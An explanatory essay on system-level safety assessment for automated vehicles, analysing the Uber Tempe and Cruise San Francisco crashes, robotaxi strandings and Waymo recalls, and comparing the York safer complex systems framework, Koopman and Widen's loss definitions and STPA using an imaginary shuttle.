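Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it could not determine the object's direction of travel, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When an object in a lane stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, the software predicted that it would travel along that lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a marked crossing only after consistently tracking that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

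The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for the first second of an emergency, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. Uber also intended the delay to give the safety driver time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid her within the braking limit Uber had set, which was about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

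The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It found that her inattention was a typical effect of supervising automation. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car about five months before the crash.

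The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

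Each of Uber's decisions had a reason, but together they left one distracted driver as the only effective protection. Suppressing automatic braking made sense only if the driver was alert. Removing the second employee gave the driver more to do and left nobody else in the car to notice that she was looking at her phone.

A fault tree could easily have understated this risk. Suppose the software mishandles one crossing pedestrian in 1,000, and analysts assume the driver is looking away 1% of the time. An AND gate multiplies the two probabilities, giving one unprotected pedestrian in 100,000. The Tempe driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and at that rate the result would be about one in 3,000.

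An FMEA of the hardware would not have helped either, because the car reported no sensor or system failure. A HAZOP would have had a better chance, because applying the guide word *intermittent* to the function "classify objects" leads directly to a pedestrian whose classification keeps changing. The software also could not account for people crossing between junctions. This is a clear gap in the specification, of the kind that ISO 21448 covers, although that standard appeared four years after the crash.

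The danger was foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers had occasionally met people crossing away from junctions, and their training covered the situation. Established methods with modest additions could therefore have found the technical hazards, but Uber was poorly organised to use them. According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

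In *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021) trace the crash through three levels: government, management, and the technical system with the people who use it. Arizona let companies test with a person in the car without applying for permission. Burton and colleagues attribute the state's loss of control partly to a lack of expertise and to a conflict between accommodating business and regulating it. At Uber, they point to weak engineering and release processes under market pressure, and to the transfer of responsibility to the safety driver. At the technical level, developers underestimated how pedestrians, the road layout, the software and the driver's attention would affect one another. They conclude that decisions at higher levels at least partly caused both the software's limitations and the driver's behaviour.

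The analysis relies on the NTSB's facts, and the investigators had already criticised both Uber and Arizona. It adds an account of how the levels are connected. It conflicts with the investigation on one point. Burton and colleagues call the driver inadequately trained, but the investigators found that she had taken a three-week course and knew the system, and they blamed poor supervision instead.

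Uber's later changes show that most of the technical conflicts could be solved. The updated software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and Uber gradually removed the one-second delay. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second employee back in the car.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the lights in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her and stopped, then drove on for about six metres with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

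The main technical record is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It contains an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope.

The two accounts differ over the first impact. The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her only by starting to brake at that instant, and judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The taxi started braking about half a second later. Koopman also examines the taxi's earlier behavior. While the woman was still crossing its lane, the taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because the software predicted that she would have left the lane before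 it arrived. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other.

The dragging came from a longer chain of events:

1. The woman was so close to the front of the taxi that its own body largely hid her from the lidar. The software's estimate of her position was wrong, and it classified the impact as a side collision.
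2. That classification triggered a pull-over to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
3. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had a mislabelled lane edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
4. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving.
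5. The woman's body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The software detected the mismatch between the wheel speeds, treated it as a loss of normal performance and stopped the taxi. Otherwise it might have driven as far as 30 metres.

A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The map error comes closest to one, and an FMEA could have included it, but would probably have listed a harmless effect, such as "vehicle stops a few metres further on". The error became dangerous only when combined with a misclassified collision and a person under the car.

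The hazard in the pull-over would also have been easy to miss. The maneuver was meant to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition, so a conventional analysis would mainly consider what happens if the vehicle fails to perform it. In this incident, the taxi pulled over when it should have stayed still. To find that hazard, analysts would have to ask when a correctly executed command could hurt someone.

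Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. This is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the taxi wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November. According to NHTSA (2025), the company said a taxi with the update would have remained stationary.

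The way Cruise was organised also delayed its response. Some of the remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, saw or heard what happened, but the company's incident team at first graded the crash as minor. Most employees could not have learned of the dragging until a message at 3:45 the next morning. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services, although a bystander did. Cruise did not take its fleet off the road, and California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the crash.

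By then Cruise, which has since closed, had also lost the regulators' trust. In the first meetings with state and federal officials, Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems may have kept the officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to mislead the regulators.

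Cruise commissioned both investigations. Smith (2024) noted that the law firm's clients also included General Motors, Cruise's parent company, and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports are as favourable to Cruise as possible. The most damaging findings are therefore the easiest to trust, including Exponent's statement that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

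### Harm without a crash

A vehicle that stops can also put people at risk without hitting anyone. By the time Koopman and Widen wrote in 2024, San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the number to 74. In one reported incident, a robotaxi dragged downed power lines and emergency barrier tape along a street. Eleven of the 74 cases occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country.

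Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person. The counts are evidence of a recurring hazard, but they don't establish its size because they don't show how long crews were delayed or how often human drivers obstruct crews.

Robotaxis have also stopped in large groups. In one case, they stopped after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network and cut their communications. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if an earthquake or other disaster knocked out communications or the power supply to traffic lights. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco again left robotaxis stranded.

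Remote assistance can turn a power cut into a traffic jam. Suppose a town has 100 of the imaginary shuttles, and each needs a remote operator's permission to continue about once every five hours. If each request takes three minutes, the fleet needs

20 requests per hour × 3 minutes = 60 minutes of work per hour.

A power cut could overwhelm a company with three operators on duty, even though one can just keep up in normal conditions. With the traffic lights out, every shuttle needs permission at each dark junction, or about once every ten minutes of driving. Three operators can handle 60 requests an hour, so on average only ten shuttles are moving at any moment and the other 90 are standing in the road. If the phone network fails as well, all 100 will stop.

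An analysis of a single shuttle would miss this because it would treat stopping as the safe response and assume the remote operator is available. Fault trees can represent a cause that disables several parts at once, but the analysts would have to include the whole fleet, its operators, the phone network and the traffic lights. They would also have to count blocked streets as a loss.

The strandings and the Cruise crash call for conflicting design changes. A taxi that waits for permission to move after every collision is less likely to drag someone, but more likely to block an ambulance. If separate teams assess the two hazards, each team may reduce its own hazard in a way that increases the other.

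### School buses and closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble with situations that the company's engineers almost certainly anticipated. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's robotaxis drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company finished rolling out a software update on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. It reported no collisions.

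The incidents continued, and on 6 November 2026 the federal agency opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked, according to The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. The agency said that most of the reported incidents had occurred after the rollout.

The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem, though it may have reduced it. The cars had been in service with the new software for almost a year, and a larger fleet would encounter more buses. To measure any improvement, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update.

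A hazard list would not have prevented this, since it would obviously have included "fails to stop for a school bus". The weak point was verification. If engineers test an update on 300 stopped buses and the car behaves correctly every time, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses on a school day could still pass up to ten of them. Developers can run more tests in simulation, but then they have to show that the simulated buses are realistic enough.

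Roadworks have caused similar trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California barred the company from the state's freeways because its vehicles had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

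Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed an update for that problem on 6 November.

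The police officer's case resembles the two pedestrian crashes. Uber's software discarded a woman's history when her classification changed, and Cruise's lost track of a woman who had just been hit a few metres away. In all three cases, the sensors or software lost information that still mattered, although the published description of Waymo's collision is too brief to establish the same cause. The HAZOP team for the imaginary shuttle raised this problem when it considered a pedestrian who disappears behind a signpost for half a second. This old technique can therefore help engineers identify the problem, but not choose which of the many possible interruptions to test.

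Waymo attributes the freeway incidents to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries. It also says, based on its overall crash statistics, that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Both this claim and the regulators' concerns could be justified, because a fleet can have a good overall record and still handle school buses badly. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for specific defects and patterns of dangerous behaviour, and has not historically based its decisions on a vehicle's net risk. Federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California.

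### The limits of hindsight

We cannot conclude from these incidents that a broader analysis would have prevented them, because anyone who analyses them now knows how they ended. Burton and colleagues describe their study of the Tempe crash as post-hoc. An analyst can work backwards from a death and pick out the decisions that led to it, but an analyst at Uber in early 2018 would have faced many other possible chains of events, most of which never happened.

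How foreseeable an accident seems also depends on how much detail its description includes, and someone who knows the outcome can choose whichever description supports their argument. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the taxi could have tracked the woman. Few teams would have listed the case of a pedestrian who is hit by one car, carried along and thrown in front of another. But "a person may be under the vehicle after a collision" is a simple possibility that does not depend on how the person got there.

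Evidence from before an accident is more convincing. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's own test drives and training had covered people crossing between junctions. Koopman and Widen raised the question of a power failure more than a year before the San Francisco power cut. In 2021, Burton and colleagues examined British plans for cars that would keep themselves in lane on motorways. They pointed out that the draft rules ignored the red X that marks a closed lane and did not require the cars to be able to leave that lane. Five years later, Waymo issued its recall over closed freeway lanes.

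Waymo's system is different, and an experienced motorway engineer might have spotted the British problem without any special method. Warnings that came true are also easy to remember. A fair comparison would include the warnings that led to nothing, since each one takes up engineers' time, and the accidents that conventional analysis prevented, which leave no crash to investigate.

The companies' own hazard analyses are missing from the comparison too. Because the two Cruise investigations excluded safety engineering, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's analysts overlooked the possibility of a trapped pedestrian or considered it and accepted the risk. Cruise needed a better way to find hazards if they overlooked it, but if they accepted it, the fault lay in how the company made decisions, and a new method of analysis might have changed nothing. Analysts can find out whether another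 method is better at finding hazards only by trying it on a design before anyone knows what will go wrong and comparing the results with those of the established methods.

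## What would a holistic safety assessment have to cover?

To compare a broader method fairly with the established ones, people must first agree on what it should cover. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) called for a "holistic approach" after specialists from aviation, the car industry and machine learning spent a week in discussion and agreed that safety is a property of a whole system, not of a component. But developers cannot comply with that call, and regulators cannot check whether they have, without a list of the interactions to examine, the losses to count and the evidence to produce.

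Two groups have done much of the work towards listing what a holistic safety assessment would have to cover. Simon Burton, John McDermid, Philip Garnett and Rob Weaver built a framework for tracing failures in complex systems, and Koopman and Widen redefined what counts as a loss.

### Emergent behaviour

The reason to assess a whole system is that it can show emergent behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives the usual definition: behaviour of the whole that arises from interactions among the components, and that nobody could deduce from the components alone. In stop-start motorway traffic, for example, one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes a little harder, and half a kilometre back the cars are standing still, although no driver made a mistake and no car is faulty.

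Burton and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which even someone who knew the parts and their interactions would not predict the behaviour. Taken literally, this would make a holistic assessment pointless, because no analysis could find an emergent hazard in advance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) offers a more practical definition, in which an emergent property has a short description at the level of the system and a needlessly complicated one at the level of its components. A traffic jam, for example, is easy to describe as a wave travelling backwards along the road, but hard to describe car by car. Under this definition, analysts can find emergent hazards if they model the system at the right level.

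Burton's group also holds that some emergent failures can be discovered. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two kinds of aircraft accident. If a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, a component has failed. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were systemic failures, because the danger came from the flight-control software, the aircraft and the pilots acting together. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a simulation with pilots responding to failures could have revealed the problem.

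### The safer complex systems framework

A University of York team developed the framework in a study for Engineering X, a safety programme founded by Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. The team drew on accidents and near-accidents in aviation, road transport, healthcare and supply networks.

They describe a chain from the causes of complexity, through their consequences, to systemic failures. Controls can interrupt the chain at design time or in operation, and worsening factors strengthen the causes or weaken the controls. The team looks for all of these in three layers. Governance covers laws, standards and regulators. Management covers the organisations that design, run and maintain the system. The task and technical layer covers the machine and the people who use it or are exposed to it, including those who never agreed to take part. The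 table lists some of the team's entries.

| | Governance | Management | Task and technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | Several jurisdictions; rapid technical change | No single owner; long supply chains | Open surroundings; interdependent parts |
| Consequences | Competing objectives; standards that lag behind technology | Risk passed to people who may not know it | A gap between what people intend and what the specification states |
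| Systemic failures | Regulators allow an unsafe system into service | Unfair distribution of risk; nobody accountable | The machine and its operators have different pictures of the world |
| Worsening factors | No coordinating authority | Reliance on casual labour | Rare events; supposedly independent events that are linked |
| Controls at design time | Standards that set outcomes | A safety management system | Hazard analysis; simulation; redundancy |
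| Controls in operation | Acting on incidents in other systems | Watching operating data for early signs of trouble | Rehearsing for emergencies |

An Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw illustrates the last of the systemic failures. The pilots had landed in bad weather, but the aircraft's logic classified it as still flying and delayed the ground-braking systems by about ten seconds. The Cruise taxi's software made a similar error when it treated a person under the car as a side collision.

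The team divides controls into those that provide robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, and those that provide resilience, the ability to stay safe through unforeseen ones. A heater that keeps ice off the shuttle's lidar provides robustness, while a release handle that lets a firefighter roll a stopped shuttle aside provides resilience, because it works whatever caused the stop. Established hazard analysis leads naturally to the heater. A team is more likely to think of the handle if it assumes that some of its predictions will be wrong.

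As it stands, the framework is closer to a checklist than to a method of calculation. It shows only the broadest links between its entries, and an assessor cannot use it to work out which of them matter most. Two of its authors later made it more demanding. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, set out principles that amount to three requirements for a developer:

1. Analyse the causes of complexity and uncertainty at all three layers, estimate the resulting risk and choose measures to reduce it.
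2. Argue that the design measures make the system robust against known problems and resilient to unknown ones.
3. Argue that measures in operation will uncover new hazardous conditions, and have procedures ready for changing the system, its assessment and its operating rules when they do.

A regulator can check whether a developer has done each of these, although judging the quality of the arguments is harder. Burton and McDermid also want regulators to consider how hard the machine's task is to specify and test when deciding on approval. They say a function that warns drivers about speed limits is much easier to assure than one that recognises pedestrians in a city. They leave the criteria for measuring that difficulty to future research.

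### A closed lane on a British motorway

Burton and colleagues used the framework to analyse Britain's draft rules for lane-keeping cars. The rules did not cover the red X that closes a motorway lane, though human drivers must move out of a lane marked with one.

The team first set the scope to include the road infrastructure, all traffic (automated or not), the emergency services, the regulations and the responsible authorities. If they had assessed only the car, they could have missed the problem, because a car that drove past a red X would have met every requirement in the vehicle regulation.

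At the governance layer, multiple jurisdictions lead to the systemic failure of unclear liability. One set of rules covers the motorway and another covers the vehicle, and each can look complete to the people who wrote it. If a car continues in a lane closed by a red X and hits a broken-down van, its manufacturer can cite the vehicle regulation and the road operator can cite the sign.

At the task and technical layer, the causes are variety and interconnection. Cars from different makers may react differently to the same sign. One might stop in the closed lane while another hands control back to its driver. Some human drivers may also follow an automated car that they see go past a red X. Testing one car on an empty road would not reveal either problem.

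The proposed design control is to add the signs to the vehicle specification and make different manufacturers' cars behave consistently, backed by regulation if necessary. In operation, the road's equipment could direct the cars, for example by moving them all out of a closed lane in the same direction. It could also move two lanes of cars apart to open a path for an ambulance.

This second control creates a new hazard. Once the road can steer traffic, a fault or cyberattack could send every connected car the wrong way at once, so the team calls for another round of analysis that includes the new connection. A conventional review might well have found the missing sign. The framework contributes more in the later steps, where the analysts consider how the problem affects other drivers and then check their own remedy for hazards.

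### Which losses count, and who bears them

The York team concentrates on how failures arise. Koopman and Widen begin with the result, and propose new meanings for the basic terms.

| Term | Proposed meaning | Effect on the shuttle's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property, the environment or the machine itself, harm to people or animals, and negative effects on society | A blocked ambulance counts, whoever is to blame |
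| Risk | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to those with a stake in it | Ten minor incidents in one poor district may matter more than ten spread across a town |
| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on another aspect of the system | The fire service can ask for a limit on obstruction |
| Acceptable | Meeting every safety constraint, as a safety case shows | A low crash rate is not enough if the shuttle breaks another constraint |

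The phrase "pattern of losses" covers harm that moves from one group to another. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. After the cars are introduced, it has 50, with 10 in vehicles and 40 on foot. Net risk, the total expected harm, has halved, but a pedestrian is now twice as likely to die. A constraint that no group's risk may rise would rule this system out, or at least force the developer to fix the problem before expanding.

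Constraints also reduce the amount of analysis needed. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that examining every hazard in the surrounding traffic and emergency systems is usually beyond a vehicle developer's scope and resources, so they would turn the known problems into rules of behaviour. For example, a car might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the software calculates that a collision is unlikely. Testers can check whether the car follows that rule by using a fire engine on a closed road.

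The proposed definition of a safety case omits UL 4600's reference to a given environment, so the safety case has to show who or what keeps the machine within its operating domain. It also has to cover misuse, such as an operator switching on a motorway-only system on a road with junctions. The requirement still has no acceptance threshold. Troubitsyna and colleagues reported that specialists did not yet share an understanding of how much risk is acceptable while a vehicle is leaving its domain.

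These definitions are arguably too broad. The York team counts only direct or indirect harm to human health and excludes purely economic losses, so a stopped shuttle that makes commuters late is not a safety problem under its definition. Koopman and Widen could count the delay as a loss, though they reply that some losses may deserve a very low severity. That keeps a delay from outweighing a broken leg, but somebody still has to set the weights, and the definitions include no procedure for settling a dispute between, say, a bus company and a fire service.

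Safety requirements can also be too strict. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns that rules based on an absolute idea of safety leave developers legally uncertain and could keep the technology off the road altogether, because any vehicle that provides transport carries some risk. Koopman and Widen prefer to say that a system has acceptable safety rather than call it simply "safe". Their scheme would still have this problem if a stakeholder insisted on a constraint of zero obstruction or zero injuries.

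### Four kinds of interaction

The framework, the definitions and the incidents together point to four kinds of interaction that an assessment should cover.

A holistic assessment would have to cover failures that arise between components. One robotaxi crashed into the rear half of an articulated bus. According to Koopman and Widen, it had detected both halves, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the back. Interactions can also make backups fail. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in December 2014, it replayed stored inputs to a redundant system, which then failed in the same way. Assessors should ask for every backup to be tested with the input that stopped the main system.

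A holistic assessment would have to cover the system's interactions with operators and remote staff. The Tempe crash showed how automation can make its own supervisor less attentive. The York team adds the case of a person who is responsible for an action but lacks the means to carry it out, which it calls an authority mismatch. The shuttle has one by design. Its remote operator is responsible for getting it moving again and can give it permission to continue, but cannot drive it if the software fails to move it. Assessors can look for such mismatches by listing each person's duties beside the controls that person has.

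**With other road users, emergency crews and infrastructure.** A correct decision may endanger someone else. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives the example of hard braking, which assessors should judge partly by whether it causes a crash behind. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, with a van 10 metres behind at the same speed. The distance needed to stop is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If the shuttle brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it stops in

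11.1² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 10 metres.

The van travels 17 metres in the 1.5 seconds its driver takes to react, and then needs another 10 metres to stop, or 27 in all. Only 20 metres are available, so the van hits the shuttle. If the shuttle brakes half as hard, it takes 21 metres to stop, and the van stops in time. But a pedestrian 15 metres ahead is safe only if the shuttle brakes hard. Analysts who consider only the pedestrian will always choose hard braking. Including the van gives them a reason to make the shuttle slow down earlier, wherever parked cars could hide someone.

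Vehicles in a fleet that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another has just become stuck, so that stuck vehicles do not accumulate there. This rule is sensible for one car, but it could send a whole fleet down the same side street. Assessors therefore need to simulate the fleet at its planned size, including how vehicles respond to one another's failures.

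### Three kinds of outcome

For each interaction, an assessment should ask about three kinds of outcome.

A holistic assessment would first have to cover injury. Most assessments already cover physical injury, but *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that current standards lack formal ways to capture psychological hazards. A passenger locked in a stationary shuttle with traffic swerving around it may be badly frightened without being physically hurt. There is precedent for counting this as harm, since the British defence standard that supplied UL 4600's definition of a safety case includes psychological injury in its definition of harm.

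Indirect harm reaches people through another system, as when a patient waits longer for an ambulance. It can also build up slowly. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis could increase deaths even if they were as safe as human-driven cars, because they would draw passengers from public transport, which is far safer than either.

Shifted harm falls on people other than those a measure protects. The braking shuttle shifts risk from the pedestrian to the van driver. When an operator relies on firefighters to move its stranded vehicles, the firefighters take on work and danger. Assessors have to report results separately for each group to detect these shifts, because a total will hide them.

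### The shuttle that stops

In the shuttle's original design, stopping was the safe response to a fault or an uncertain classification. The table applies both lists to that response.

| Interaction | What could go wrong | Outcome | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | The backup computer rejects the same image as the main one, so the shuttle cannot pull over | Indirect harm from a blocked lane | A test that feeds the backup the image that stopped the main computer |
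| Remote staff | The operator lets the shuttle continue while a child is hidden beneath the camera's view | Injury | Trials with dummies in every blind spot |
| Road users and emergency crews | A van hits the stationary shuttle beyond a bend; an ambulance cannot pass | Shifted harm; indirect harm | Stopping trials with traffic behind; measured ambulance delays on narrow stretches |
| Fleet | Other shuttles queue behind the first | Indirect harm | A simulated network failure with every shuttle in service |

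The ambulance row shows how much the answer can depend on the scope. The shuttle's route leads to a hospital. Suppose ten shuttles serve the route, and each stops for permission for three minutes once every five hours. The fleet then makes two stops an hour, so a shuttle is stopped on the route for six minutes of every hour, or 10% of the time. If a quarter of the stops are on stretches too narrow to pass, the road is blocked 2.5% of the time. With 40 ambulances using the whole route each day, about one a day will meet a blocked road.

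An assessment of a single shuttle would put the figure at one ambulance every ten days, and one that counted only collisions would put it at zero. Every stop in this example is a correct response by a working vehicle. The calculation is no harder than a fault tree, and it points to cheap remedies, such as a few passing places or a rule that the shuttle never waits for permission on a narrow stretch if it can safely reach the end.

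### Where does the assessment stop?

A holistic assessment has to define the system it covers, because otherwise the assessor has nothing definite to assess and the scope could grow without end. An assessment of an ambulance, for example, could extend to the hospital, the health service and the national budget. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) draws on long experience of critical systems such as aircraft flight control, and the first of its four main questions is "What is the system?"

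Burton and colleagues propose that analysts set an initial scope, carry out the analysis, and widen the scope if they find that something outside it matters. For the shuttle, analysts might begin with the vehicle, its remote operators and the route. For the ambulance calculation, they would add the ambulance service, because its vehicles share the road, but not the hospital's staffing, which has no effect on how long a shuttle blocks a lane. They might leave the phone network out and write down an assumption about it, such as "the connection is available 99.9% of the time". If the operators' records later show 98%, the analysts have to reconsider leaving it out.

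*Safer Complex Systems*, by McDermid and colleagues at York, also reserves system-wide analysis for properties that cannot be localised. It recommends modular designs with well-defined interfaces wherever practicable, so that engineers can establish many safety properties part by part. For example, they can assess the brake pads on their own, but they need to study the town to assess the shuttle's decision to stop. Holistic assessment therefore takes far less work than its name suggests, and engineers can keep using FMEA and fault trees for what they do well.

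Analysts can use the rule to decide when to widen the scope, but not to decide when they have widened it enough. Koopman and Widen's constraints help, because a developer can finish checking a fixed list of rules, but the list covers only problems that someone has already thought of. In practice, a budget or a launch date will often end the analysis. Readers can judge the decision to stop only if the analysts have recorded what they left out and why.

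The choice of scope also serves particular interests. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that people draw boundaries in a social setting, that their biases affect the result, and that the choice can be seen as political. For example, a town council has a strong reason to include passengers who switch to a shuttle from a safer bus service, but the shuttle company has little reason to include them. Both could follow the rule honestly and still produce different assessments of the same vehicle. Publishing the scope before the results would at least let outsiders challenge it.

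### Who would do the work, and does it help?

Nobody owns the whole system, which the York team lists among the causes of complexity and which is also an obstacle to the team's own proposal. The shuttle company controls the vehicle, the town controls the road, a telephone company runs the network and the health service sends the ambulances. None of them can order the others to share data or change a design. Burton (2021), in *Automated driving and safety*, asks the industry to develop risk analysis that covers vehicles, infrastructure and surroundings together, but an industry body would have no authority over a fire service. A regulator might have that authority, and the York team raises the possibility of a single national regulator for all modes of transport. That regulator would be responsible for both road and vehicle rules, but not for telephone networks or hospitals.

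The same gap between demand and practice exists for AI in general. In May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up research priorities for AI safety at a meeting in Singapore. They wanted assessments to cover how AI systems interact with users, tools and each other, as well as the processes and incentives inside the companies that build them, but found that audits of this kind are uncommon.

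There is little evidence that the York framework improves decisions. It was presented as an initial version that can so far help explain a system or an accident but cannot yet predict risk. Each control still has to be matched to the causes it works against. The framework's central idea is that causes pass between its three layers, but Burton and McDermid wrote in 2023 that existing techniques did not model how this happens.

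In September 2020, 131 people from 20 countries tested the framework in two online workshops and found it broadly helpful. However, Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems resources* notes that it had been evaluated on only a limited subset of complex systems. The programme then commissioned more cases, and Engineering X's *scs case studies* presents 18 successes and failures from around the world. These can teach engineers what to look for, but they are limited because they were analysed in hindsight.

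A few engineers have started to move towards trials on projects whose outcome is still unknown. *Complex Systems Guidance* (Hobbs and Parsons, 2025) describes a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, that has been applying its guidance on complex systems to possible projects. The exercise produced surprises, and the group has already had to change the guidance.

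## Does analysing control and interaction find hazards that failure analysis misses?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis in which engineers look for control commands that could lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, introduced it in 2004, and it has become the best-known alternative to FMEA and fault trees. It should suit accidents like the Cruise crash, in which the taxi dragged a woman along the road while pulling over as designed.

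### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson built STPA on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is an accident model, or a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. FMEA and fault trees are based on a model in which accidents result from a chain of failures. In STAMP, an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a process do not keep it within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks, a requirement is missing, an operator has the wrong information, or two controllers give conflicting commands.

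*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident without a component failure. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors in the legs. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected the signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The sensors and software both worked as designed, but the software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

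The basic unit of the model is a control loop. A controller, which can be a person or software, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using decision rules and a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. The lander's process model wrongly recorded that the craft had landed. The Cruise taxi's process model recorded a side collision when there was a person under the car.

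The control loops form layers. Managers control operators through instructions and staffing, regulators control companies through rules, inspections and permits, and both also need feedback. Uber's supervisors had little feedback because they rarely reviewed the video of the safety driver in Tempe. A fault tree does not easily represent that gap, whereas in STAMP it is the same kind of problem as a bad sensor reading.

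### The four steps, applied to the shuttle

An STPA analysis starts with losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, and for the shuttle we can take two: someone is injured or killed, or a patient reaches the hospital late. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. It has to be something that the designers can influence. They cannot decide when an ambulance will come, but they can influence whether the shuttle is standing in its way. Three hazards are enough here:

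- H1: The shuttle comes too close to a person or an object.
- H2: The shuttle stands where other traffic is likely to hit it.
- H3: The shuttle blocks the road to emergency vehicles.

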